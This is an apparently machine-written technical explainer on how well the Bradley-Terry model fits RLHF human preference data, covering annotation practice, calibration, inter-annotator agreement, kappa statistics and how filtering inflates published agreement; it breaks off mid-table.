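# How well the Bradley-Terry model fits the human preference data used in RLHF

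## Preference data, the Bradley-Terry model and what a good fit means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between responses. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each response a score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The formula has to account for a lot of variation in people's choices, because two annotators who judge the same pair typically agree only about 60 to 75 percent of the time.

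Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to contractors' comparisons of pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Language model developers later replaced the clips with text.

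### How people make and label a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has chosen as better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected one of the best-known preference datasets. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. "Better" only means better than the other response. Both responses may be correct, or both wrong, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

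Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A common scale has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; Bai and colleagues used eight points and no tie. Little of this detail reaches the reward model. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison at the weakest level of preference and counted the rest as wins of equal weight. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and counted a tie as half a win for each response. These decisions affect later measurements of fit, because removing the closest comparisons makes annotators look more consistent than they were on the full set.

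Most datasets hold one label per pair. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data would be about as worthwhile for the effort as a smaller dataset checked more intensively. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. Labeling a pair again takes money and time that could have gone to a new pair. With 100,000 judgments, a team can label 100,000 pairs once or 25,000 pairs four times. Chat data is harder to relabel because each pair comes from one person's conversation, which a second annotator would have to read first.

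Few datasets have several labels per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of those four labels, picked at random, for each comparison in its training set, to imitate ordinary RLHF data. HelpSteer2 originally included only aggregate scores, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual annotations in *Diverging Preferences* (2025).

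### The formula and how developers fit it

Call the scores of two responses to the same prompt rA and rB. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that an annotator chooses A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The difference rA − rB is the reward gap. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, converts this gap into A's win probability. Each extra point of reward gap multiplies the odds that A wins by about 2.72.

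| Reward gap | Odds on A | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so a score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately, so a poem that scores 5 is not necessarily a better answer than code that scores 3 on another prompt. Doubling every score keeps the ranking but turns a 73 percent favourite into an 88 percent favourite. The spread of the scores therefore reflects how consistently people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

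Lambert explains that developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs one number for the whole response. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. A pair adds 0.13 nats (natural-log units) to the total if the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if it trails by two, so confident mistakes add the most.

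If annotators choose A in 70 percent of a large group of pairs that the reward model cannot distinguish, the average loss on the group is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins is exactly 70 percent. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) accordingly describes training as moving predicted win probabilities towards the observed win rates. However, a single pair with one label has an observed rate of 0 or 100 percent, so a network large enough to memorise its pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening the score gaps. For this reason, developers commonly stop training after one pass through the data.

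Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast RLHF with the model's traditional use. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between language models, 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons for each. In RLHF data, a response typically appears in only one comparison. A single win or loss is not enough to estimate its score, so the network has to infer the score from the text, using what it learned from other pairs. This complicates every test of fit, because wrong probabilities may mean either that people do not choose according to the formula or that the network has not found the right scores.

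### Three claims in one formula

Anyone who fits the Bradley-Terry model takes on three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, which has to combine qualities such as accuracy, tone and length. These scores restrict how preferences between different pairs can relate. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, each score gap is one point, so A is two points above C and must beat it 88 percent of the time. The model also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, while the model has only n−1 free parameters. Some score gap will therefore fit any split of votes between two responses, but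 the model cannot fit every set of win probabilities among three. A dataset that compares each response with only one other therefore cannot directly contradict the claim that a single score per response explains preferences.

The logistic curve is the model's link function, which turns gaps between scores into probabilities. The Thurstone-Mosteller model instead uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues say that the two fitted models usually come out very similar. The logistic curve follows if a response's appeal at the moment of judging is its score plus a random disturbance from a Gumbel distribution. Under this curve, the chance that a rater prefers the lower-scored response shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this was true of human raters, so they assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at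 random. Their adjustment lowers the probability that the rater prefers the higher-scored response from 98 to 93 percent at a gap of 4, and limits it to 95 percent however wide the gap.

One set of scores is used for all annotators, so the scores are fitted to the pooled preference probability, which is the share of the whole annotator population that would choose A over B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning as fitting one score function to these population probabilities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled probability as an average over people. An average of logistic curves is not generally a logistic curve, so an exact fit may be impossible even if every individual follows the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly.

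A single set of Bradley-Terry scores can misfit pooled preferences even when each annotator follows the model. For example, if half the annotators put A four points above B and B level with C, and the other half put A level with B and B four points above C, then in the pooled data A beats B 74 percent of the time and B beats C 74 percent of the time. One set of scores fitted to those two figures predicts that A beats C 89 percent of the time. The true figure is 98 percent, because every annotator puts A four points above C.

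Few people defend the three claims as exactly true. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and does not assume that human values are literally scalar or logistic. The important questions are how large the errors are and which pairs they affect.

### Why labels on the same pair differ

The same person may choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rare direct test, in which ten participants judged 75 response pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent for preferences they had first called strong and 59 percent for slight ones. The sample is tiny, and the scale had a middle option, so some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.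 Still, a good deal of inconsistency seems to occur within individuals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people with a weak preference worth learning, such as someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts, from people who have no view and answer only because the task requires it. Widely used datasets rarely include repeat judgments by the same person, which would be needed to tell these cases apart.

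People also misread, click the wrong button or miss an error in the text. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

People also have lasting differences of taste. Zhang and colleagues studied diverging preferences, which are pairs where annotators favor opposite responses more than slightly, and sorted samples of them by apparent cause. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Verbosity was a factor in 38 percent of the sampled cases from MultiPref and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14 and 24 percent, respectively. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the pairs and agreed with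 one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was just under 0.6), so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the percentages.

One label per pair reveals nothing about which of these is at work. Take a pair on which a randomly chosen annotator picks A with a chance of 70 percent, and suppose that a single cause explains the whole split:

| Cause of the 70/30 split | A single label favours A | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves later |
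|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers from day to day | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Everyone prefers A, but slips 30% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| 70% of people always prefer A, 30% always B | 70% | 58% | 100% |

Asking a second person does not help in this example. Asking the same person again would reveal a stable difference of taste, but telling a slip from a change of mind requires an outside standard of what is correct. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns the same reward gap, 0.85, to all three rows. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from annotators who are each perfectly consistent but biased in their own way, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. They note that it can equally be derived from randomness in the choice itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of three or more responses,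 not just pairwise choices.

Having only a few labels per pair can also mislead. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) took the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. The groups may really differ, but chance could also explain this result. If each of the four annotators independently had an 80 percent chance of picking the same response, and never declared a tie, the groups would choose opposite winners on 11 percent of such items.

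### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

All three measures of fit are computed on pairs held out from training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the annotator chose the response with the higher score. Log loss is the quantity minimized in training, computed on the held-out pairs. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when the model gives a response a 70 percent chance of being chosen, annotators should choose it 70 percent of the time. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) writes this condition as E[Y | q] = q, where q is the predicted probability and Y is 1 if the response is chosen and 0 if it is not. The paper also warns that calibration on one mix of pairs does not guarantee calibration on another.

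A model can rank the two responses correctly in every pair and still get the probabilities badly wrong. For example, half the pairs in a test set might be close, with 60 percent of people preferring the more popular response, and half might be clear, with 90 percent preferring it.

| Predictor | Prediction on close pairs | Prediction on clear pairs | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
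| Correct scores | 60% | 90% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Correct scores times three | 77% | 99.9% | 75% | 0.70 |
| Same probability for every favourite | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

Tripling the scores doesn't change any ranking, so accuracy stays the same. But favourites now given a 99.9 percent chance of winning lose one time in ten, and the log loss is slightly worse than that of a coin toss. The 75 percent accuracy is also the highest any predictor could reach here, known as the accuracy ceiling, because a quarter of the individual choices go against the majority. The predictor in the third row is calibrated, since favourites given a 75 percent chance do win 75 percent of the time, but it cannot distinguish close pairs from clear ones. Of the measures here, only the log loss reflects this defect.

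How much the probabilities matter depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, which is true when a developer generates several responses and keeps the best. Bai and colleagues used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and wanted a given increase in reward to correspond to a predictable increase in how often people prefer the response. For that purpose, it is a minor problem if the gaps between scores are all too wide by the same factor, because dividing every score by that factor corrects them. Gaps that are too wide for some kinds of response pairs and too narrow for others are harder to correct.

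### The order of the checks

The first step in checking the fit on a real dataset is to measure the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators who judge the same pair make the same choice. This rate shows how much variation there is to explain. Converting it into a noise level gives the accuracy ceiling, which is needed to judge whether 70 percent accuracy is poor or nearly perfect. The next step is to estimate how many labels are wrong, to try to separate mistakes from honest disagreement. Predicted win rates are then compared with held-out single choices, and after that with the actual split of votes on pairs with several annotators. The tests of the single score and the logistic curve come last because they need more specialised data, such as comparisons among several responses to the same prompt.

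## Measuring how often annotators agree

Measuring agreement requires pairs that at least two people have judged independently, so a team has to plan this overlap while labeling is under way. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), OpenAI's study of Reddit post summaries, most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool.

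In some later projects, many more annotators label the same items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators all judged the same 400 pairs. Data like this show how opinion splits on each pair, though two labels per pair are enough to calculate an overall agreement rate.

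### Labeling a shared subset

The shared pairs should be a random sample of the dataset, and annotators should not see one another's answers. Each annotator should also see the two responses in a random order. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but annotators may also lean towards the response they read last. If everyone sees the same order, such a shared lean raises the agreement rate for reasons unrelated to the responses' content.

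Estimating the agreement rate precisely takes a fairly large sample. If the true rate is near 70 percent, 400 doubly labeled pairs give a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.5 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,000 pairs. Several of the published rates below are based on far fewer pairs.

When more than two people compare the same two responses, the agreement rate is the share of annotator pairings in which both made the same choice. In one hard case from Stiennon and colleagues, seven labelers compared two summaries of a post about shopping for a wedding dress. Four chose one summary and three chose the other, so 9 of the 21 pairings agreed, or 43 percent. Near-even splits in small groups routinely give rates below 50 percent, so a low rate on one comparison does not mean the annotators did worse than chance.

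Extra labels on disputed items can also distort average agreement. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had people compare actions that an AI agent might take with private information, such as sending an email, and sought more annotations when there was no clear majority. An item with six labels has 15 pairs of annotators, while an item with two has one. Giving every pair equal weight would let the disputed items dominate the average, so they weighted by item.

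### Ties

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate by more than ten percentage points. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of responses and can answer A, B or tie. Both choose A on 32 pairs, both choose B on 27 and both call a tie on 5. They choose opposite responses on 16 pairs, and on the other 20, one calls a tie and the other picks a response. They agree on 64% of all pairs, but on 79% of the pairs where neither calls a tie.

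| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a third answer | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| No tie option, and undecided annotators guess | 59 plus half of 25, of 100 | 71.5% |
| Drop every pair on which either annotator calls a tie | 59 of 75 | 79% |

Stiennon and colleagues dropped comparisons on which either person was indifferent, as in the last row. HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, so that annotators would look harder at small differences. A published agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

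The agreement expected by chance also depends on the number of options. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for each comparison. All three agreed on 39 percent of items and exactly two agreed on another 53 percent. That gives a majority on 92 percent of items, but three people guessing at random would produce one on 62.5 percent. The share of pairs of annotators who agree is a better measure. All three pairs agree when the vote is unanimous and one in three agrees when it splits two to one, so 57 percent of pairs agreed overall, against 25 percent for random guessing.

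### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa adjusts the raw rate for the agreement expected by chance. *PaperArena* (2025) gives the standard definitions: the observed rate p_o is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label, and the chance rate p_e comes from how often each rater used each label. Kappa is then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

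In the example with 100 pairs, suppose each annotator chose A 45 times, B 40 times and tie 15 times. Two people who used the labels this often but ignored the responses would agree on 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15², or 38.5 percent of pairs. The annotators actually agreed on 64 percent, which is 25.5 percentage points above chance. The most they could have exceeded chance by is 61.5 points, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.41.

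When annotators choose between two responses, with no ties and each position winning half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 63 percent gives a kappa of 0.26, 73 percent gives 0.46, and 80 percent gives 0.60. *PaperArena* calls values above 0.8 near-perfect, which would require more than 90 percent raw agreement in this setting.

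Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree, if one label is much more common than the others. Tamber and colleagues also asked whether each response left out relevant information. Annotators agreed on 75.8 percent of these labels, but kappa was 0.12. They marked 16.5 percent of responses as omitting something, so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 72 percent of the time. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case from a check of benchmark materials, in which one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 percent of the time, but kappa was zero.

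*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is steadier when labels are unbalanced because it defines chance agreement differently. On the omission labels in *PrivacyAlign*, AC1 would be about 0.67, compared with a kappa of 0.12. Both figures are correct under their own definitions of chance agreement. Reporting the raw agreement rate and the frequency of each label beside the corrected figure helps readers see why it is high or low.

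Datasets with graded preferences often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used quadratic weights, which make the penalty proportional to the squared distance between two answers. If A is scored as 1, a tie as 0 and B as −1 in the running example, the squared distances between the annotators' answers add up to 84, compared with 169.5 expected by chance. The weighted kappa is 1 − 84/169.5 = 0.50, higher than the ordinary kappa of 0.41 because many of the disagreements involved a tie. The quadratic weighted kappa equals the correlation between two raters' scores when those scores have the same average and spread. Converting it back into an agreement rate requires the full table of answers.

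### Rates from 2020 to 2023

The familiar range of 60 to 75 percent agreement comes largely from a few projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that extended RLHF from summaries to general instructions. Anthropic compared its crowdworkers' choices with those of its own researchers on the helpful-harmless data. The Safe RLHF project trained separate models for helpfulness and safety, and tested whether crowdworkers were more consistent when they judged the two separately.

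| Project | Who was compared with whom | Which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | Summaries from one supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Summaries from one supervised model | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | Reward model's training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other | Responses to general instructions | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
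| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labelers with each other | Responses to general instructions | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Anthropic, helpful-harmless | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 320 test comparisons | About 63% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers with each other | One overall judgement per pair | 61.65% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers with each other | Helpfulness judged separately | 69.00% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers with each other | Safety judged separately | 66.53% |

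In the summarisation study, labelers appear to agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other. The reported margins are one standard error, so the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would not be surprising, because OpenAI trained its labelers to match the researchers' judgements and kept those who did. Across the whole training set, weighted by how much each labeler contributed, labelers agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time.

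In the InstructGPT data, the held-out labelers agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did, even though only the training labelers had passed a screening test. This is contrary to the expectation that selection improves agreement. Both groups came from the same vendors, but different instructions may be part of the reason. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and the held-out labelers produced no training data.

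Anthropic's figure is lower partly because it chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, and checked their agreement with researchers only afterwards. The figure comes from 320 comparisons, so its 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points either way. Anthropic also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because its reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. But the comparisons came from data without the weakest preferences, which should have made agreement easier.

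### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets cover more kinds of tasks. *SciArena* (2025) is a site where researchers vote between models' answers to questions about scientific literature. *TaP* (2025) presents a way to generate preference data in many languages and checks it against human judgements. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on legal questions, and *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides.

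| Dataset | Who was compared with whom | Which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciArena* | Researchers with a second expert in a similar field | 400 pairs of answers, with tie and "both bad" options | 82% |
| *TaP* | Human annotators with each other | 300 pairs of responses, with a tie option | Nearly 80% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Human annotators, double-blind | 5 percent of 1,331 pairs, with a scoring rubric | About 80% |
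| Tamber and colleagues | Online annotators with each other | 1,350 pairs of agent actions, screened by language models | 78.1% |
| *ReFigBench* | Human annotators with each other | 154 pairs of rebuilt figures, with frequent ties | 59.1% |
| *SocialArena* | Three annotators with each other | Social-intelligence comparisons, with four options | 57% |

The range of agreement rates has widened, mostly at the top. Rates near 80 percent are now common, whereas *TaP* gives 60 to 75 percent as the usual level in earlier work. But most of the high rates were measured under conditions that make agreement easier, such as using subject experts, a rubric or pairs that models had already screened for a clear winner, so they are poor evidence that ordinary annotators now agree more about ordinary chat responses. The low rates at the bottom of the table are not directly comparable with the older ones either,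 because both of the tasks that produced them had more ties or more options than a forced choice.

Small samples also make these agreement rates imprecise. Five percent of the legal pairs is about 67, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. For *ReFigBench* the margin is about 8 points. Its automated judge matched human choices 72.4 percent of the time, compared with a human agreement rate of 59.1 percent, but the judge's figure leaves out human ties. Unless the human figure also leaves them out, the comparison favours the judge.

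### What raises and lowers the rate

People agree less when the responses are similar in quality. Researchers in the summarisation study agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, which paired two randomly varied summaries from the same RLHF-trained model. They agreed about 80 percent of the time when one summary came from a model without RLHF and the other was written by a person. Their agreement with labelers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest.

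The mix of hard and easy pairs can by itself produce most of the difference in agreement rates between two datasets. If people agree on 65 percent of hard pairs and 80 percent of easy ones, a dataset with four hard pairs for every easy pair will have an agreement rate of 68 percent. With the proportions reversed, the rate rises to 77 percent, even though the same people are judging in the same way. Developers who compare several outputs of one strong model should therefore expect lower agreement than those who compare strong models with weak ones. An agreement rate can serve as a benchmark for a reward model only if it comes from the same mix of pairs as the test set.

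Screening pairs for clear differences raises measured agreement. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if three language models all rated both responses sensible, all three flagged a privacy leak in at least one response, and a majority rated the same response better. Human agreement on these pairs was 78 percent, which is probably higher than it would be on unscreened pairs.

Expertise helps in some settings. The researchers who judged answers in *SciArena* had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The site also removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points from answers, which eliminated one source of disagreement. The researchers agreed with another expert 82 percent of the time and repeated their own earlier choice 94 percent of the time after at least two weeks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators repeated their own choice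 only 68 percent of the time. This inconsistency limits what expertise or instructions can achieve, because people who judge independently cannot, on average, agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves.

The results by field suggest that experts can be consistent and still disagree. In the humanities and social sciences, the researchers who annotated for *SciArena* repeated 96 percent of their own choices but agreed with a colleague on only 78 percent. In healthcare, the figures were 91 and 87 percent. Each field contributed only 100 pairs, so the differences between fields may be partly due to chance. Knowing the subject does not guarantee high agreement either. OpenAI's researchers had designed the summarisation task and still agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time.

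Annotators agree more often on narrower questions. Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project agreed 7 percentage points more often when they judged helpfulness alone than when they gave one overall preference, and 5 points more often when they judged safety alone. To give an overall preference, each person must decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and people may decide this differently. A rubric also removes some of these decisions, but annotators who follow a detailed one may agree because they apply the same rules, so their labels are weaker evidence of what they would have preferred without it.

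Discussion has the largest effect on agreement. The OpenAI researchers' agreement rose to about 95 percent in cases they had discussed with one another. Discussion must therefore have resolved much of their disagreement, whether it arose because someone had missed a detail or because they had not decided how to weigh accuracy against coverage. But discussed labels are no longer independent, and a confident colleague can persuade the others without being right, so the 95 percent rate does not apply to data that people labeled alone.

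Teams can instead discuss disagreements before the main round of labeling. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trained a reward model on video preferences, five annotators rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs, discussed their conflicts and repeated the process until agreement stabilised. They then rated the main dataset by the standards they had agreed on. In a milder approach, Tamber and colleagues had each annotator record a first answer, then showed them an AI-generated list of the information in the two responses and let them revise. This can catch oversights, but it also gives everyone the same list to work from.

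### How filtering changes the published figure

Many teams remove disputed labels before they publish a dataset or calculate its agreement. The effect of this filtering is unusually clear in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, because their developers reported kappa at several stages. Zhang and colleagues later calculated kappa for MultiPref, and for HelpSteer2 with all annotations restored. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the newest release in the series, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and languages.

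| Data | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref preferences | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, calculated from ratings | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | After clearer guidelines and quality control | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | After removing samples with widely spread ratings | 0.791 |
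| HelpSteer2-Preference | Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three closest labels per pair, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | After also removing pairs with an average near zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest labels per pair, without widely spread pairs | 0.890 |

The agreement figures for different kinds of label are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one response's helpfulness rating from the other's, and a difference between two noisy ratings is noisier than either. Agreement on direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses was 0.489 before filtering. Still, every unfiltered figure in the table is below 0.5, and every figure after full filtering is close to 0.8 or higher.

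Part of the rise in agreement between HelpSteer2 ratings came from better annotation. The developers clarified unclear cases in the guidelines, and each annotation went through at least two human reviews. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest and kept the three closest ratings out of as many as five. In all, they and their vendor excluded about half of the annotations. The published kappas do not separate the effect of better judgement from the effect of this selection.

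Keeping only the closest labels raises agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three coins must match, so the three closest labels are always unanimous and the filtered dataset shows perfect agreement. The distortion is smaller in HelpSteer because its preference scale has six levels and many pairs had only three or four annotators, but the filter still raises agreement. The 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference is therefore weak evidence of how often two of its annotators would agree on a new pair. The filter may also hide differences between groups. The general, science and programming parts all had agreement between 0.894 and 0.897, even though their hiring standards differed.

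Filters also remove some pairs on which annotators disagree. HelpSteer2-Preference left a pair out of reward model training if its average preference rounded to zero, as happened when two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. These pairs made up 22 percent of the samples. Another 10 percent had already been removed because the three closest labels were too far apart. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry model should give many of these pairs a win probability near 50 percent, so testing on the remaining pairs doesn't show how well the model fits where preferences are closest.

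Filtering by how strongly a single annotator preferred one option, as Anthropic did when it dropped the weakest preferences, has a similar effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models on only the 291 of 821 judgements marked "much better", because participants had often changed their minds about slight preferences. Neither dataset needed a second annotator for this filtering, so it is easy to overlook when the release contains only a winner for each pair.

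More agreement does not always make the data more useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model did better when they kept labels in which people had little confidence. Removing labelers with lower agreement did not help either. But they still chose among reward models using only validation labels above a confidence threshold, which they set separately for each labeler so that the labels would match the researchers' choices 80 percent of the time. Accuracy on that validation set cannot be compared with the 72 percent agreement rate of the full training data, because the filter removed many of the comparisons on which people disagree.

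## Converting an agreement rate into a noise level

When two annotators choose opposite responses, only one of them has gone against the majority of the population, so the share of choices that go against the majority is usually smaller than the share of disagreements. An agreement rate of 70 percent therefore does not mean that 30 percent of the labels are wrong, or that no reward model can be more than 70 percent accurate. The difference between the two shares depends on whether people disagree a little on every pair or a lot on some pairs, which cannot be determined from the agreement rate alone.

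### The conversion

Let p be the pooled preference probability, the share of all annotators who would choose A over B. Two annotators picked at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². If p is 80 percent, they agree 64 + 4 = 68 percent of the time.

The margin m = 2p − 1 makes this easier to average over a dataset. It is A's lead over B: 0 when people split evenly, 0.6 when they split 80 to 20 in A's favour, and 1 or −1 when they are unanimous. The chance of agreement on a pair is then (1 + m²)/2. If a is the agreement rate for the whole dataset and E means the average over its pairs,

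E[m²] = 2a − 1

With two options that each win half the time, this is the same number as Cohen's kappa.

The best any predictor can do is pick the response that most people prefer. A randomly chosen annotator makes the same choice with probability (1 + |m|)/2, so the accuracy ceiling is (1 + E|m|)/2. This formula needs the average size of the margin, while the agreement rate gives the average of its square. The two averages limit each other. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so E|m| is at least 2a − 1. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so E|m| is at most √(2a − 1). Therefore

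a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is highest when every pair has the same margin. The whole dataset can then be described by a single reward gap, or by a single flip rate if the majority's choice counts as correct.

| Agreement rate | Upper limit of the accuracy ceiling | Flip rate if equal on all pairs | Matching reward gap | Lowest reachable log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
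| 60% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| 63% | 75.5% | 24.5% | 1.13 | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| 72.6% | 83.6% | 16.4% | 1.63 | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| 75% | 85.4% | 14.6% | 1.76 | 0.35 to 0.42 |

An agreement rate a narrows the highest possible accuracy only to a range 10 to 13 points wide, but it narrows the lowest possible log loss to a range of 0.07 nats or less. The lowest possible Brier score is exactly (1 − a)/2, where the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A team that knows only its agreement rate can therefore judge a reward model's probabilities more precisely than its accuracy.

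The conversion assumes that both annotators come from the same population, choose independently and have to pick a response. If both tend to favour the response shown second, or they discuss the pair first, they agree more often and the margins look wider than they are. The upper limit also depends on how ties are handled. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, forcing undecided annotators to guess gave an agreement rate of 71.5 percent and an upper limit of 83 percent. Dropping ties gave 79 percent and 88 percent, but the higher limit applies only to the 75 pairs on which both people had a preference.

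Sampling error in the agreement rate also affects the upper limit, and the effect grows as agreement falls. An error of one point in the agreement rate moves the limit by about 1.1 points when agreement is near 60 percent and 0.7 points when it is near 75 percent.

### One agreement rate, several kinds of dataset

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. At least three very different datasets would produce that rate:

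| Dataset | How people split | Accuracy ceiling | Lowest reachable log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits | 84 to 16 on every pair | 84% | 0.45 |
| Smooth mix | Anywhere from even to unanimous (a symmetric beta distribution) | 80% | 0.42 |
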